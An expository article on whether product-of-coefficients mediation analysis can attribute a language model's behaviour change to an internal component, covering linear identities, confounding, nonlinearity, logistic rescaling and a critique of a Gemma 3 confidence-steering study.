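# Can a Product-of-Coefficients Indirect Effect Attribute a Neural Network's Behaviour Change to an Internal Component?

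## Mediators, internal features and the kinds of behaviour change

Mediation analysis is a causal inference method that splits the effect of a cause on an outcome into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Researchers in psychology and epidemiology have long used it to study people. Since about 2020, others have applied it to neural networks, where the intermediate variable is part of the network and the outcome is something the network does. The cause is usually called the treatment (X), the intermediate variable the mediator (M), and the result the outcome (Y). X = 0 is the baseline condition and X = 1 is the changed one.

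*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a standard example. A drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug is X, aspirin intake is M and recovery is Y. The total effect is the difference in recovery between taking the drug and not taking it. The direct effect is the drug's effect on recovery without the extra aspirin, and the indirect effect is its effect through the aspirin. A manufacturer who hopes to stop the drug from causing headaches needs to know the direct effect, because patients will then no longer take the extra aspirin.

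In a linear system, the indirect effect is the product of two coefficients, a and b, but it can't be measured directly for a single patient. Pearl's method is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Researchers can learn that amount only by giving the patient the drug, and the patient then no longer counts as untreated. Studies of people therefore have to rely on assumptions.

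### The same triangle in a language model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the analysis from the aspirin example to GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. In the paper's worked example, the prompt was "The nurse said that" and the outcome was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The two probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. The treatment replaced "nurse" with "man", which changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4% and the ratio to 13.1.

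The mediator was an internal part of the network, such as a single neuron. Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

### Components, the residual stream and features

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Training sets the network's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. A forward pass is one computation from input to output. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input.

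*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer architecture in terms that most later work has adopted. The network turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP block is a small feedforward network that processes each token position independently (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). GPT-2 small, the model researchers usually study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. A component is a part of the network whose output a researcher can replace, and the most common examples are heads and MLP blocks.

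All of these parts communicate through the residual stream, a running sum. A layer adds its output to the stream and overwrites nothing:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

A final step converts the stream into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Each head or MLP block adds its output to the stream, so what was already in the stream also reaches the later layers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every such mediator therefore has a bypass by construction, and that for an attention head the bypass includes the other heads in its layer. This bypass corresponds to the direct arrow from drug to disease in the aspirin example. The later layers then apply nonlinear functions to the sum of what came through the mediator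 and what went around it. Taking the whole stream at some layer, at every token position, as the mediator would avoid the bypass, but the indirect effect would then equal the total effect, and the analysis would not locate the effect in any particular part of that layer.

Components are convenient because the architecture already defines them, but they seldom correspond to concepts. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. A researcher would like to know whether the refusal was mediated by a concept of toxicity or by a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. There is no reason to expect a single head or neuron to represent toxicity, so researchers also work with features, which are quantities read from the activations and taken to represent something meaningful.

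The feature is often a direction in the space of activations, and its value is how far the current activation vector extends along that direction. One example is Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a direction in each of several open-weights models that is associated with behaviour typical of a helpful, professional assistant. The other common source of features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is called a latent, and researchers try to work out what it represents from the texts that activate it. Mueller and colleagues note that finding either kind of feature requires a module outside the original network, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. They also note that sparse autoencoders are correlational, so researchers need a separate experiment to show that a latent influences the model's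 behaviour.

The outcome is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competing one. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio that Vig and colleagues used, so replacing "nurse" with "man" moves the logit difference between "he" and "she" from about −2.0 to about +2.6. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also note that a change that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

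### Rerunning the network

Activation patching is the standard way to intervene on a component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP block. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replaces that component's output with the saved one, and records how much the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. Outputs can be copied in either direction between an original prompt and its altered version (noising and denoising), and the two directions can give different results.

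In steering, which is cruder, the researcher picks a vector v and a strength α and adds αv to the hidden state h at some layer during the forward pass. Researchers usually compute v from contrasting examples, for instance by averaging the difference between activations on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full the argument for treating these operations as causal experiments. A structural causal model consists of external variables with a probability distribution, internal variables, and a deterministic function that computes each internal variable from its direct causes. A forward pass fits this description. The input supplies the external variables, the activations and logits are the internal ones, and the weights and architecture fix the functions. An intervention replaces one function with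 a constant, and the network then recomputes everything downstream. The causal graph is known because it is the graph of the computation. (This is a claim about the network as an object of study. McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks learn causal models of the world.) Chatbots usually pick each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so their replies vary, but the logits for a given text do not.

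A patient cannot be both treated and untreated, but as Vig and colleagues observe, a model can be run on the same sentence under any intervention. Researchers can also save the activation that a head would have had under the other prompt and reuse it. This removes most of the estimation problem in human studies, but difficulties remain with the definition of an indirect effect and with the intervention itself.

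### Three treatments that go by one name

People may have quite different causes in mind when they speak of a change in a model's behaviour, so the cause, X, has to be specified before an indirect effect means anything.

In the nurse example, X is a change of input, so the weights and every function in the causal model are the same in both conditions. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used the same kind of treatment on arithmetic. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, pairs of questions that differed only in the numbers, copied the output of one block from one run to the other, and measured how far probability shifted between the two answers. At the last token of the prompt, the MLP blocks around layer 20 had a large effect, but the effect was much smaller when both questions had the same answer, such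 as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The result therefore depends on which change of input is used.

X can also be a steering vector that the researcher adds partway through the network at run time, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. Within a single forward pass, nothing before that point changes, so no earlier component can mediate the effect, however much it matters when the prompt changes. If the mediator is the activations' projection onto that same vector at the same layer, the treatment changes the mediator directly. The effect of X on the mediator, which is the first leg of the triangle, can then be calculated without an experiment.

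Finally, X can be training. The baseline is a model before some further training, the changed condition is the same model afterwards, and both receive the same prompt. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for instruction following. It transplants one component's trained weights into the base model and measures how much this restores an internal signal for following instructions. It patches weights because a component can look critical in its activations when it collects or amplifies signals from upstream, even if training made the relevant change elsewhere. In a causal model, a new prompt changes the values passed through fixed functions, whereas training changes the functions themselves, and may change both those that compute M and those that turn M into Y.

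The answer for one of these treatments may not hold for another. Vig and colleagues ran their profession prompts through a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights and found an average total effect of 0.12, against 112 in the trained model (both as proportional changes in the ratio), so the effect of the input depends almost entirely on the weights. Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on arithmetic questions with three numbers, after which it answered about 40% of them correctly. An indirect effect through the middle-to-late MLP blocks at the last token appeared only after fine-tuning. In both studies, X was a change of prompt. Stolfo and colleagues therefore measured how much of the prompt's effect ran through those blocks before and after fine-tuning. To measure how much of the improvement from fine-tuning ran through them, X would have to be the fine-tuning itself.

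### The question in two halves

Whether an indirect effect can attribute a behaviour change to an internal component depends first on whether "the part that runs through M" is well defined in a nonlinear system. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If the aspirin is kept at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so there is no direct effect in Pearl's sense. If aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, then supplying it without the drug has no effect either, and the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient took the drug and recovered. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) raises the corresponding worry about networks. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the head may not still contribute 0.5 once another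 head upstream has changed. The same change in the head's output would always have the same effect in a linear network, but in a transformer this has to be checked.

The definition also requires that we can set the mediator to the value it would have had under the treatment, while everything that does not depend on it stays at baseline. For the output of a head, this means overwriting some numbers. A feature is harder to set, because it is a single reading from a vector with hundreds or even tens of thousands of entries, and many different changes to the vector produce the same reading. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) posits a hidden variable z, such as formality or truthfulness, that shapes the model's internal state, and describes steering as an attempt to approximate a change in z by adding a vector v to that state. Adding v changes the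 reading along v, but it may also change the readings of other features whose directions overlap with v, and it may leave out other effects that a real change in z would have had.

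## The product of coefficients and why it adds up in linear systems

Suppose that the mediator responds to the treatment in a straight line, and that the outcome responds in a straight line to both. Leaving out the intercepts, which play no part here, two equations describe the system:

M = aX + e1

Y = c'X + bM + e2

The coefficient a is the change in M for one unit of X. The coefficient b is the change in Y for one unit of M with X held fixed, and c' is the change in Y for one unit of X with M held fixed. The error terms e1 and e2 stand for everything else that affects M and Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

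Y = c'X + b(aX + e1) + e2 = (c' + ab)X + (b·e1 + e2)

The number in front of X is now the total effect, c, so

c = c' + ab

*Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) uses the example of an educational programme (X), the homework a student does (M) and an exam score (Y). If the programme adds two hours of homework a week and each hour adds three points, homework accounts for six points. If the programme also adds four points in other ways, its total effect is ten points.

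Some texts swap c and c'. Zhao, Lynch and Chen (2010), in *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny*, write c' for the total effect and c for the direct one, so their identity is c' = (a × b) + c.

### From guinea pigs to Baron and Kenny

*Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) traces the practice of multiplying along paths and adding across them to the population geneticist Sewall Wright. He invented the method in 1918 and soon applied it to the coat patterns of guinea pigs, to find out how much of the variation came from heredity and how much from the environment. He drew a diagram with an arrow for each direct causal relation and gave every arrow a coefficient. Multiplying the coefficients along each path between two animals, then adding the products, gave their correlation. Two littermates were connected by three paths, two through the parents' genes and one through the environment they shared. Wright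 took some coefficients from Mendel's laws and solved for the rest. He attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities in development, which left almost nothing for the environment.

As Dong explains, Wright could multiply coefficients along a path because he assumed linear relations, and could add the products across paths because he assumed that separate influences don't interact. He drew the arrows from what he already knew about inheritance. The method estimated the strength of each arrow, but it could not derive the diagram from correlations.

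Statisticians took little notice of path analysis at first, and social scientists rediscovered it several decades later. In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published the procedure that made mediation analysis routine. A researcher runs three regressions: Y on X, M on X, and Y on both. M counts as a mediator if X predicts Y, X predicts M, M predicts Y when X is also in the regression, and the coefficient on X shrinks once M is included. By September 2009, according to Zhao and colleagues, 12,688 journal articles had cited Baron and Kenny's paper.

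The same regressions give two estimates of the indirect effect. The product method multiplies a by b. The difference method subtracts c' from c, on the reasoning that any part of the total effect that disappears when M is added to the regression must have run through M. According to VanderWeele's *Mediation Analysis* (2016), social scientists have mostly used the product method and epidemiologists the difference method. The two methods always give the same number with ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. They can disagree in logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes.

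Baron and Kenny's first step, that X must predict Y, has drawn much criticism because two routes from X to Y can cancel each other out. MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in *Mediation Analysis*, describe hypothetical factory workers whose intelligence helps them make more widgets but also makes them bored, which slows them down. The total effect of intelligence on output may be zero even though both routes are real.

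Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in data on brands that advertised during the 1994 Super Bowl. X was the number of advertisements a brand placed, M was the number of other advertisements in the same breaks, and Y was how much the audience liked the brand's advertisements, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra advertisement came with 2.53 more competing ones (a), and each competing one was associated with a fall in liking of 0.0208 (b). The product was −0.0527 and the direct effect was +0.057, so the total effect was 0.0043, which was not significantly different from zero. A journal had rejected the original study for failing the first step. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers should drop that step and require only that ab differ significantly from zero.

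The Sobel test and the bootstrap are two common ways to test this. The Sobel test divides ab by an approximate standard error, √(a²s_b² + b²s_a²), where s_a and s_b are the standard errors of a and b, and compares the result with a normal distribution. But the product of two normally distributed estimates is usually skewed, so the test misses real effects. The bootstrap doesn't assume that ab is normally distributed. It draws thousands of new samples from the data with replacement, recomputes ab in each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the Super Bowl data, that interval ran from −0.093 to −0.027. Both methods account only for sampling error, so neither can detect an error in the causal diagram.

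### What least squares guarantees

The derivation of c = c' + ab started from equations that describe how M and Y come about. The identity itself needs much less. Take any three columns of numbers, label them X, M and Y, and fit the regressions by least squares. The fitted equation for Y is

Y = intercept + c'X + bM + residual

The least-squares residual is always uncorrelated with both X and M in that sample. If we regress each side of the equation for Y on X alone, the left side gives c. On the right, the X term gives c', the M term gives b times the slope of M on X, which is ab, and the residual gives zero. So c = c' + ab exactly, whatever the variables measure, provided that all three regressions use the same rows and that M is not just a rescaled copy of X.

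The product and difference methods therefore cannot be used to check each other. Pearl points out that the two estimates remain equal even when M and Y share a hidden cause and both estimates are wrong.

Calling ab the effect of X on Y through M is a separate, causal claim. It requires that b be the amount Y would change if someone increased M by one unit without changing X, and that a and b combine by multiplication. A regression cannot establish either condition.

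One requirement is that the effects a and b are the same in every case, or at least that they don't vary together. Suppose that in half the cases X raises M by 2 but M has no effect on Y, while in the other half X has no effect on M but each unit of M raises Y by 2. The average a is 1, the average b is 1 and their product is 1, but X has no effect on Y through M in any case.

The effect of M must also be the same with and without the treatment. MacKinnon and colleagues give the example of a programme that teaches people to refuse cigarettes. Offers of tobacco lead to smoking in the control group but not among those who took the programme, so no single b describes both groups. Cui, Yang and Yang (2026) note in *Power and sample size calculations for causal mediation analysis* that the product of coefficients no longer identifies the indirect effect when the treatment and mediator interact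 in this way.

Finally, M and Y must have no common cause that the regression leaves out. A randomised trial does not guarantee this, though many researchers have assumed it does, because randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator. VanderWeele describes a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Patients who received the therapy had fewer symptoms three months later, but they were also more likely to be taking antidepressants, so the drugs might have explained the benefit. A regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressant use gave antidepressants a positive coefficient, as if they made depression worse. The estimated indirect effect was therefore harmful, and the direct effect was larger than the total effect. VanderWeele argues that the people taking antidepressants were probably those in the most difficult circumstances, such as a bereavement or a failing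 relationship. Those circumstances would have raised both antidepressant use (M) and symptoms (Y), even though the therapy was randomised.

Kenny had warned about such confounders in a 1981 paper with Charles Judd. The 1986 paper omitted the warning, and Pearl says that most researchers in the social and psychological sciences then ignored the problem.

### A mediator with no effect

The therapy trial gave an answer that was visibly absurd. An artificial example shows that the numbers can also look perfectly orderly. Let a coin flip set X to 0 or 1, let U be a background quantity unrelated to the coin, and let

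M = X + U

Y = U

Neither X nor M affects Y here, so the true b, c' and indirect effect are all zero.

The regressions give a different picture. M rises by 1 when X does, so a = 1. Since U = M − X, the outcome equals M − X in every case, and the regression of Y on both variables returns b = 1 and c' = −1 with no residual at all. Y is unrelated to the coin, so c = 0. The identity then reads 0 = −1 + (1 × 1), which is correct. (In a finite sample the coin flips will correlate slightly with U by chance. The estimates of a and c will then miss 1 and 0, but by the same amount, and the identity will still hold exactly.)

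The error comes from comparing cases that have the same M. Among those with M = 3, the untreated have U = 3 and the treated have U = 2. The treated therefore have an outcome one unit lower, although the treatment did not affect it. A regression that includes M relies on comparisons of this kind. In Pearl's account, adjusting for M only matches cases with equal values of M and does not physically disable the paths through it. The matching creates new correlations among the causes of M.

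More data would not help. The fit is perfect, so ab would pass any significance test, and Zhao and colleagues' scheme would classify the result as "competitive mediation", in which the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

This example fails Baron and Kenny's first step only because c happens to be zero. If the second equation were Y = X + U instead, M would still have no effect on Y, and the whole effect of X would be direct. But Y would equal M in every case, so the regressions would give a = 1, b = 1, c' = 0 and c = 1. All of Baron and Kenny's conditions would then hold, and the coefficient on X would fall to zero, which they regarded as the strongest demonstration of mediation.

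The sum therefore equals the total effect whether M carries all of that effect or none of it, so the equality is not evidence of mediation.

### The same confounding in a network

A researcher could apply the same recipe to a language model. In the nurse example, they would collect many prompts, replace "nurse" with "man" in a random half of them, and record a feature's value and the logit difference between "he" and "she" for each prompt. They would then regress the logit difference on the feature and the treatment to get b.

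A forward pass has no random errors, but the rest of the prompt plays the role of U. Suppose the feature responds to male-associated words and some prompts mention a beard. The word "beard" raises the feature's value, and it also raises the logit of "he" through other heads and MLP blocks. Across many prompts, the feature and the output will rise and fall together, and b will be positive even if no later layer uses the feature. Randomising "nurse" and "man" does not remove this confounding.

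The treatment can also create confounders. One of VanderWeele's conditions for the standard regressions is that X must not affect any common cause of M and Y. In a transformer it nearly always will, because swapping the word changes activations in early layers, and the residual stream carries those activations to both the feature and the layers after it.

Intervening on the feature removes the confounding. The researcher reruns a prompt with M changed by a set amount and records the change in Y. The prompt and all the activations that don't depend on M are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the difference. In the example with U, this gives b = 0. Pearl describes the equivalent experiment on students, in which researchers would have to randomise both the programme and the amount of homework. In a network, the intervention takes only one more forward pass, but its accuracy depends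 on how well the researcher can change M alone.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. The researchers fine-tuned language models to report their own internal quantities, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. The neuron is M and the report is Y, so the experiment concerns only the second leg of the triangle. On unseen ordinary text, the reports correlated highly with the true activations. The researchers then overwrote the activation with a random value during the forward pass and checked whether the report changed to match. For neurons in an early layer, at words close to the question, it often did, with correlations as high as 0.86. For late layers and earlier words, the correlation was at chance level. In those cases, the models had learned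 to predict the neuron's activation from other information about the text, as in the artificial example where Y = U.

Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. They reduced it by also overwriting activations during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new value. Reports improved slightly on ordinary text and more on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, where the original models' reports had been less accurate. This pattern is expected, because a correlation that doesn't run through the neuron depends on the kind of text that produced it.

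Those models had been trained to produce the reports, which may make the gap unusually wide. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a milder gap in GPT-2 small, which had no such training. The task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and picked out latents that fired far more strongly for one name than for the others. Switching off one such latent lowered the matching name's logit difference by about 0.7, compared with an average of 3.73. But when fifteen of them were switched off together, the model still gave the right answer on 98% of prompts. The more selective a latent was, the less effect it tended to have (r = −0.56), so ranking the latents by selectivity alone would have tended to put the weaker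 causes first.

Correlations are still useful for finding candidates. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) selects features from reasoning that a model produced naturally, and treats this step as observational. It then tests the candidates by adding to the residual stream or suppressing part of it, and compares the result with the same change to randomly chosen features.

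### Proportion mediated

People who ask how much of a behaviour change ran through a component usually want a percentage. The standard one is the proportion mediated, ab/c, the indirect effect divided by the total. If ab and c' have the same sign, it lies between 0 and 1 and reads naturally as a share. If they have opposite signs, the total is smaller than at least one of its parts:

| Indirect effect (ab) | Direct effect (c') | Total effect (c) | Proportion mediated (ab/c) |
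|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | undefined |

The ratio exceeds 1 when the indirect effect is the larger of two opposing effects, and is negative when it is the smaller. In the Super Bowl data it is −0.0527 divided by 0.0043, or about −12, which cannot be read as the share of the effect that competing advertisements explain. The ratio is large in magnitude because the two routes nearly cancel, leaving a small total to divide by.

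A small denominator also makes the estimate unstable, since a slight error in c can greatly change the ratio or flip its sign. MacKinnon and colleagues put the minimum sample at about 500 cases. They also mention a proposal to use absolute values when the signs differ, which would give the advertisements a share of 48%. That number is stable, but it compares the size of one route with the other and no longer describes the total. *manymome*, a package for the statistical language R, computes the proportion only when all the effects have the same sign.

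Even when the proportion mediated looks sensible, it has every problem that b has. In the second version of the artificial example, where Y = X + U, the proportion is exactly 1 even though M has no effect on Y.

Proportions above 1 also occur in neural networks, even when the effects are measured by intervention. Munigety ran GPT-2 small on pairs of sentences that differed only in the names, patched one attention head at a time, and expressed the change in the logit difference as a fraction of the gap between the two runs. One head in layer 9 scored 1.02. Other heads in layers 9 and 10 also scored clearly above zero, and one in layer 10 was strongly negative. Because some heads push towards the right name and others push against it, the scores cannot be read as shares of a whole. Reporting each effect in logits, with its sign, avoids suggesting that they are shares.

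## What fails when the system is not linear

Least squares guarantees c = c' + ab for any data, but the coefficients describe how a system works only if they are constants. Pearl calls this property effect constancy, meaning that one variable has the same effect on another no matter what value we hold a third at. Nonlinear systems lack it, so multiplying or subtracting their coefficients needs its own justification. According to Pearl, every attempt to generalise the product and difference methods to nonlinear systems has given "distorted and irreconcilable results".

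The method can fail in three separate ways, which people often confuse. The effect of M on Y may depend on the level of M (curvature) or on X (interaction). The total effect and its parts may also be in different units, which happens when a link function connects the predictors to a binary outcome.

### Curvature

Suppose M = X and Y = M², and X moves from 0 to 2. M also moves from 0 to 2, so a = 1, and Y rises from 0 to 4. The slope of Y against M is 2M, which is 0 when M = 0 and 4 when M = 2. Multiplying the change in M by the starting slope gives a predicted rise in Y of 0, while using the final slope gives 8.

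Suppose Y = M², and raising X by 2 moves M from 0 to 2. The indirect effect is still well defined. X affects Y only through M, so the indirect effect is 4, the direct effect is 0 and the total is 4. If X also affects Y directly, as in Y = 3X + M², the direct effect is 6, the indirect effect is still 4 and the total is 10. Only the product form fails, because no single coefficient b gives M's contribution for every move. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 2, which gives the right answer for that move, but finding it requires measuring Y at both ends. For a move from 2 to 4, the same slope predicts a rise of 4, when M's contribution rises by 12.

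The results of a regression on curved data also depend on which cases the researcher collected. Let M = X + U, where U is background variation, symmetric around zero and unrelated to X, and again let Y = M². If half the cases have X = 0 and half have X = 2, the regressions return a = 1, b = 2, c' = 0 and c = 2, correctly assigning the whole effect to M. If only one case in ten has X = 2, most of the data lie where the curve is flat, so b falls to 0.4 and c' rises to 1.6, while a and c stay the same. The direct and indirect effects still add up to the total (1.6 + 0.4 = 2), but the regressions now assign only 20% of the effect to M, even though all of it runs through M.

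The remedy is to measure the change in Y for the actual change in M, which a researcher can do in a network by setting M to its treated value and rerunning the model. Gradient-based estimates use the slope at one point, so curvature affects them directly.

### Interaction

Treatment and mediator interact when the effect of M on Y depends on X. The simplest equation with an interaction adds a product term:

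Y = c'X + bM + hXM

One more unit of M now raises Y by b + hX, which is b without the treatment (X = 0) and b + h with it (X = 1). The patient whose drug worked only with aspirin is an example.

Suppose M = X and Y = (X + M)², and X moves from 0 to 1. If we change X and hold M at 0, Y rises by 1. If we change M and hold X at 0, Y also rises by 1. When both change, Y rises by 4, so two of the four units appear only when X and M change together. More accurate measurement would not help, since all three numbers are already exact. We need a rule for assigning those two units.

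Here the interaction comes from applying a nonlinear function to a sum. Squaring M alone keeps the effects of X and M additive, but (X + M)² expands to X² + M² + 2XM, and 2XM is an interaction. The later layers of a transformer also apply nonlinear functions to the sum of a component's output and everything that bypassed it, so the two probably interact, though the interaction may be small.

The size of the interaction also depends on how we measure the outcome. Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B, and the logit of A minus the logit of B starts at −4. The change through the mediator raises this difference by 2, and the change through the direct route raises it by another 2, with no interaction. The probability of A starts at 1.8%, rises to 11.9% with either change alone, and rises to 50% with both. Each change alone adds about 10 percentage points, but together they add 48.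 The extra 28 points, more than half of the rise, are interaction on the probability scale, even though there is no interaction on the logit scale.

A regression without a product term for X and M does not show that the effect of M depends on X. The identity still holds, but b is some average of the effects of M at different values of X.

### Link functions

Many outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a patient recovers or whether a model refuses a request. Regressions for such outcomes pass a weighted sum of the predictors through a curve that turns it into a probability. Logistic (logit) regression uses the logistic curve, and probit regression uses the cumulative normal curve.

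A probit model is equivalent to a linear model of a hidden score, in which Y is "yes" whenever the score is above zero:

score = c'X + bM + e

Let a = b = 1 and c' = 0.3, so that M = X + u, and let the noise terms u and e be independent and normal, each with variance 1. Substituting for M gives

score = 1.3X + (u + e)

The score in a probit regression is unobserved, so the regression sets its scale by assuming that the noise has variance 1. When Y is regressed on X alone, the combined noise has variance 2, so the total coefficient shrinks to 1.3/√2, or about 0.92. With M in the regression, the noise is only e, which already has variance 1, so the coefficients keep their original size and c' + ab = 1.3.

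The score in this example is linear and has no interaction, but the sum still exceeds the total because the two regressions use different units. *Non-linear mixed models in the analysis of mediated longitudinal data with binary outcomes* derives the general rule for probit models. Leaving out the mediator M divides the coefficients by √(1 + b²v), where v is the variance of M that the other predictors don't explain.

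The proportion mediated then depends on the formula. The product divided by the total coefficient is 1/0.92, or 109%. The product divided by the sum of the parts is 1/1.3, or 77%. The difference method gives (0.92 − 0.3)/0.92, or 67%. All three formulas would agree in a linear regression.

Rescaling occurs even without mediation. If a = 0, X has no effect on M. With b = 1 and c' = 0.3 as before, the coefficient on X is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21, when the regression omits M and 0.30 when it includes M. The difference method therefore gives an indirect effect of about −0.09, although the true indirect effect is zero.

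Logistic regression behaves the same way, but its noise has a fixed variance of π²/3, about 3.29, so noise of the same size matters less. With the original coefficients, the total would be about 1.14. *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis* (Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues, 2019) reports that this change of scale often affects both the indirect effect and the proportion mediated, and that some researchers have proposed standardising the coefficients to avoid it. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* describes the problem as non-collapsibility, meaning that an odds ratio within groups need not match the overall odds ratio. The regression for the direct effect includes the mediator, so it is not comparable with the regression for the total effect. UC Davis' *Chapter 23*, a course handout on causal mediation, adds that in logistic regression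 the product and difference methods estimate different quantities, and neither equals the indirect effect under the modern counterfactual definition.

The usual exception is a rare outcome. When probabilities are small, the logistic curve is close to an exponential one, whose coefficients don't change scale in this way. The indirect and total effects are then approximately ab and ab + c', so *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion via the product method* gives the mediated share as ab/(ab + c'). There is no agreed cutoff for "rare". The same paper mentions 10% as an example and notes that some authors want less than 2%. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator and a Binary Outcome* requires a prevalence of at most 10% in every group defined by treatment and mediator. For common outcomes, it allows researchers to use the estimates to test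 whether an effect exists, but not to interpret their size causally. It recommends using simulation instead to estimate effects as differences in probability.

Researchers who study language models can often avoid the problem by using the logit difference as the outcome, which requires no link function. They can do this because they have access to the logits that determine the model's choice, whereas a doctor sees only whether the patient recovered.

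### A mediation analysis of confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applied the product method to a steering experiment to test whether a language model uses its confidence in an answer to decide whether to answer or abstain.

The model was Google's publicly available Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The researchers gave it 500 factual questions, each with four answers and a fifth option for abstaining. One of the four answers was always correct, but the researchers warned the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and instructed it to choose option 5 if it did not see one. They measured confidence in an option as the probability the model assigned to that option's number, after calibrating the probabilities to match the model's actual accuracy more closely.

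The treatment was a steering vector. For each question in a separate set, the researchers calculated a margin by subtracting the model's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer. They chose 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones, all of which the model had answered correctly. At each layer, they subtracted the low-margin group's average activations from the high-margin group's. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream at eight strengths, from −2 to +2.

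Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, steering raised this to 66.5% at strength −2 and lowered it to 7.0% at strength +2.

Kumaran and colleagues then asked whether steering worked by changing confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They defined two mediators in parallel:

- The confidence shift is the change in confidence in the best real answer minus the change in confidence in abstaining, both relative to the same question without steering.
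- The policy shift comes from two fitted curves that predict abstention from confidence in the best real answer, one for steered runs and one for unsteered runs. For each question, it is the difference between the two predictions at the same confidence.

Linear regressions of each mediator on steering strength gave a₁ and a₂. A logistic regression of abstention on steering strength and both mediators gave c', b₁ and b₂, and a second logistic regression on steering strength alone gave c. The last two columns of the table show each route as a percentage of c and as a percentage of the sum of all the parts.

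| Route | Change in log-odds of abstaining per unit of steering | Share of c | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift (a₁b₁) | −0.55 | 67% | 51% |
| Policy shift (a₂b₂) | −0.22 | 26% | 20% |
| Direct (c') | −0.32 | 39% | 29% |
| Sum of the parts | −1.09 | 132% | 100% |
| Total effect (c) | −0.82 | 100% | |

Kumaran and colleagues report that the two mediators' indirect effects are 67.1% and 26.2% of the total effect c. They conclude that the mediators account for 93.3% of the effect and that confidence is the main mechanism. But the indirect effects and the direct effect c' sum to −1.09, a third larger in magnitude than c. If the mediators accounted for 93% of c, the direct effect would be about 7% of c, but it is 39%. The mediators' combined share is 71% if we divide by the sum of the three effects, and 61% by the difference method.

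The paper's 95% interval for c', from −0.24 to −0.09, does not contain the estimate of −0.32, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. Any value in the interval would still make the parts sum to more than the total.

### Do the relative contributions stay interpretable?

Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and attribute it to the logit link. They write that "the relative contributions remain interpretable", citing VanderWeele's 2015 textbook *Explanation in Causal Inference*.

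This only partly solves the rescaling problem. The three parts all use coefficients from one logistic regression, so they are in the same units and we can compare them. If nothing else were wrong, the confidence route would be about two and a half times as large as the policy route. But the published percentages divide those parts by c, which comes from a different regression with different units, so the 93.3% figure has the same defect as the 109% in the probit example.

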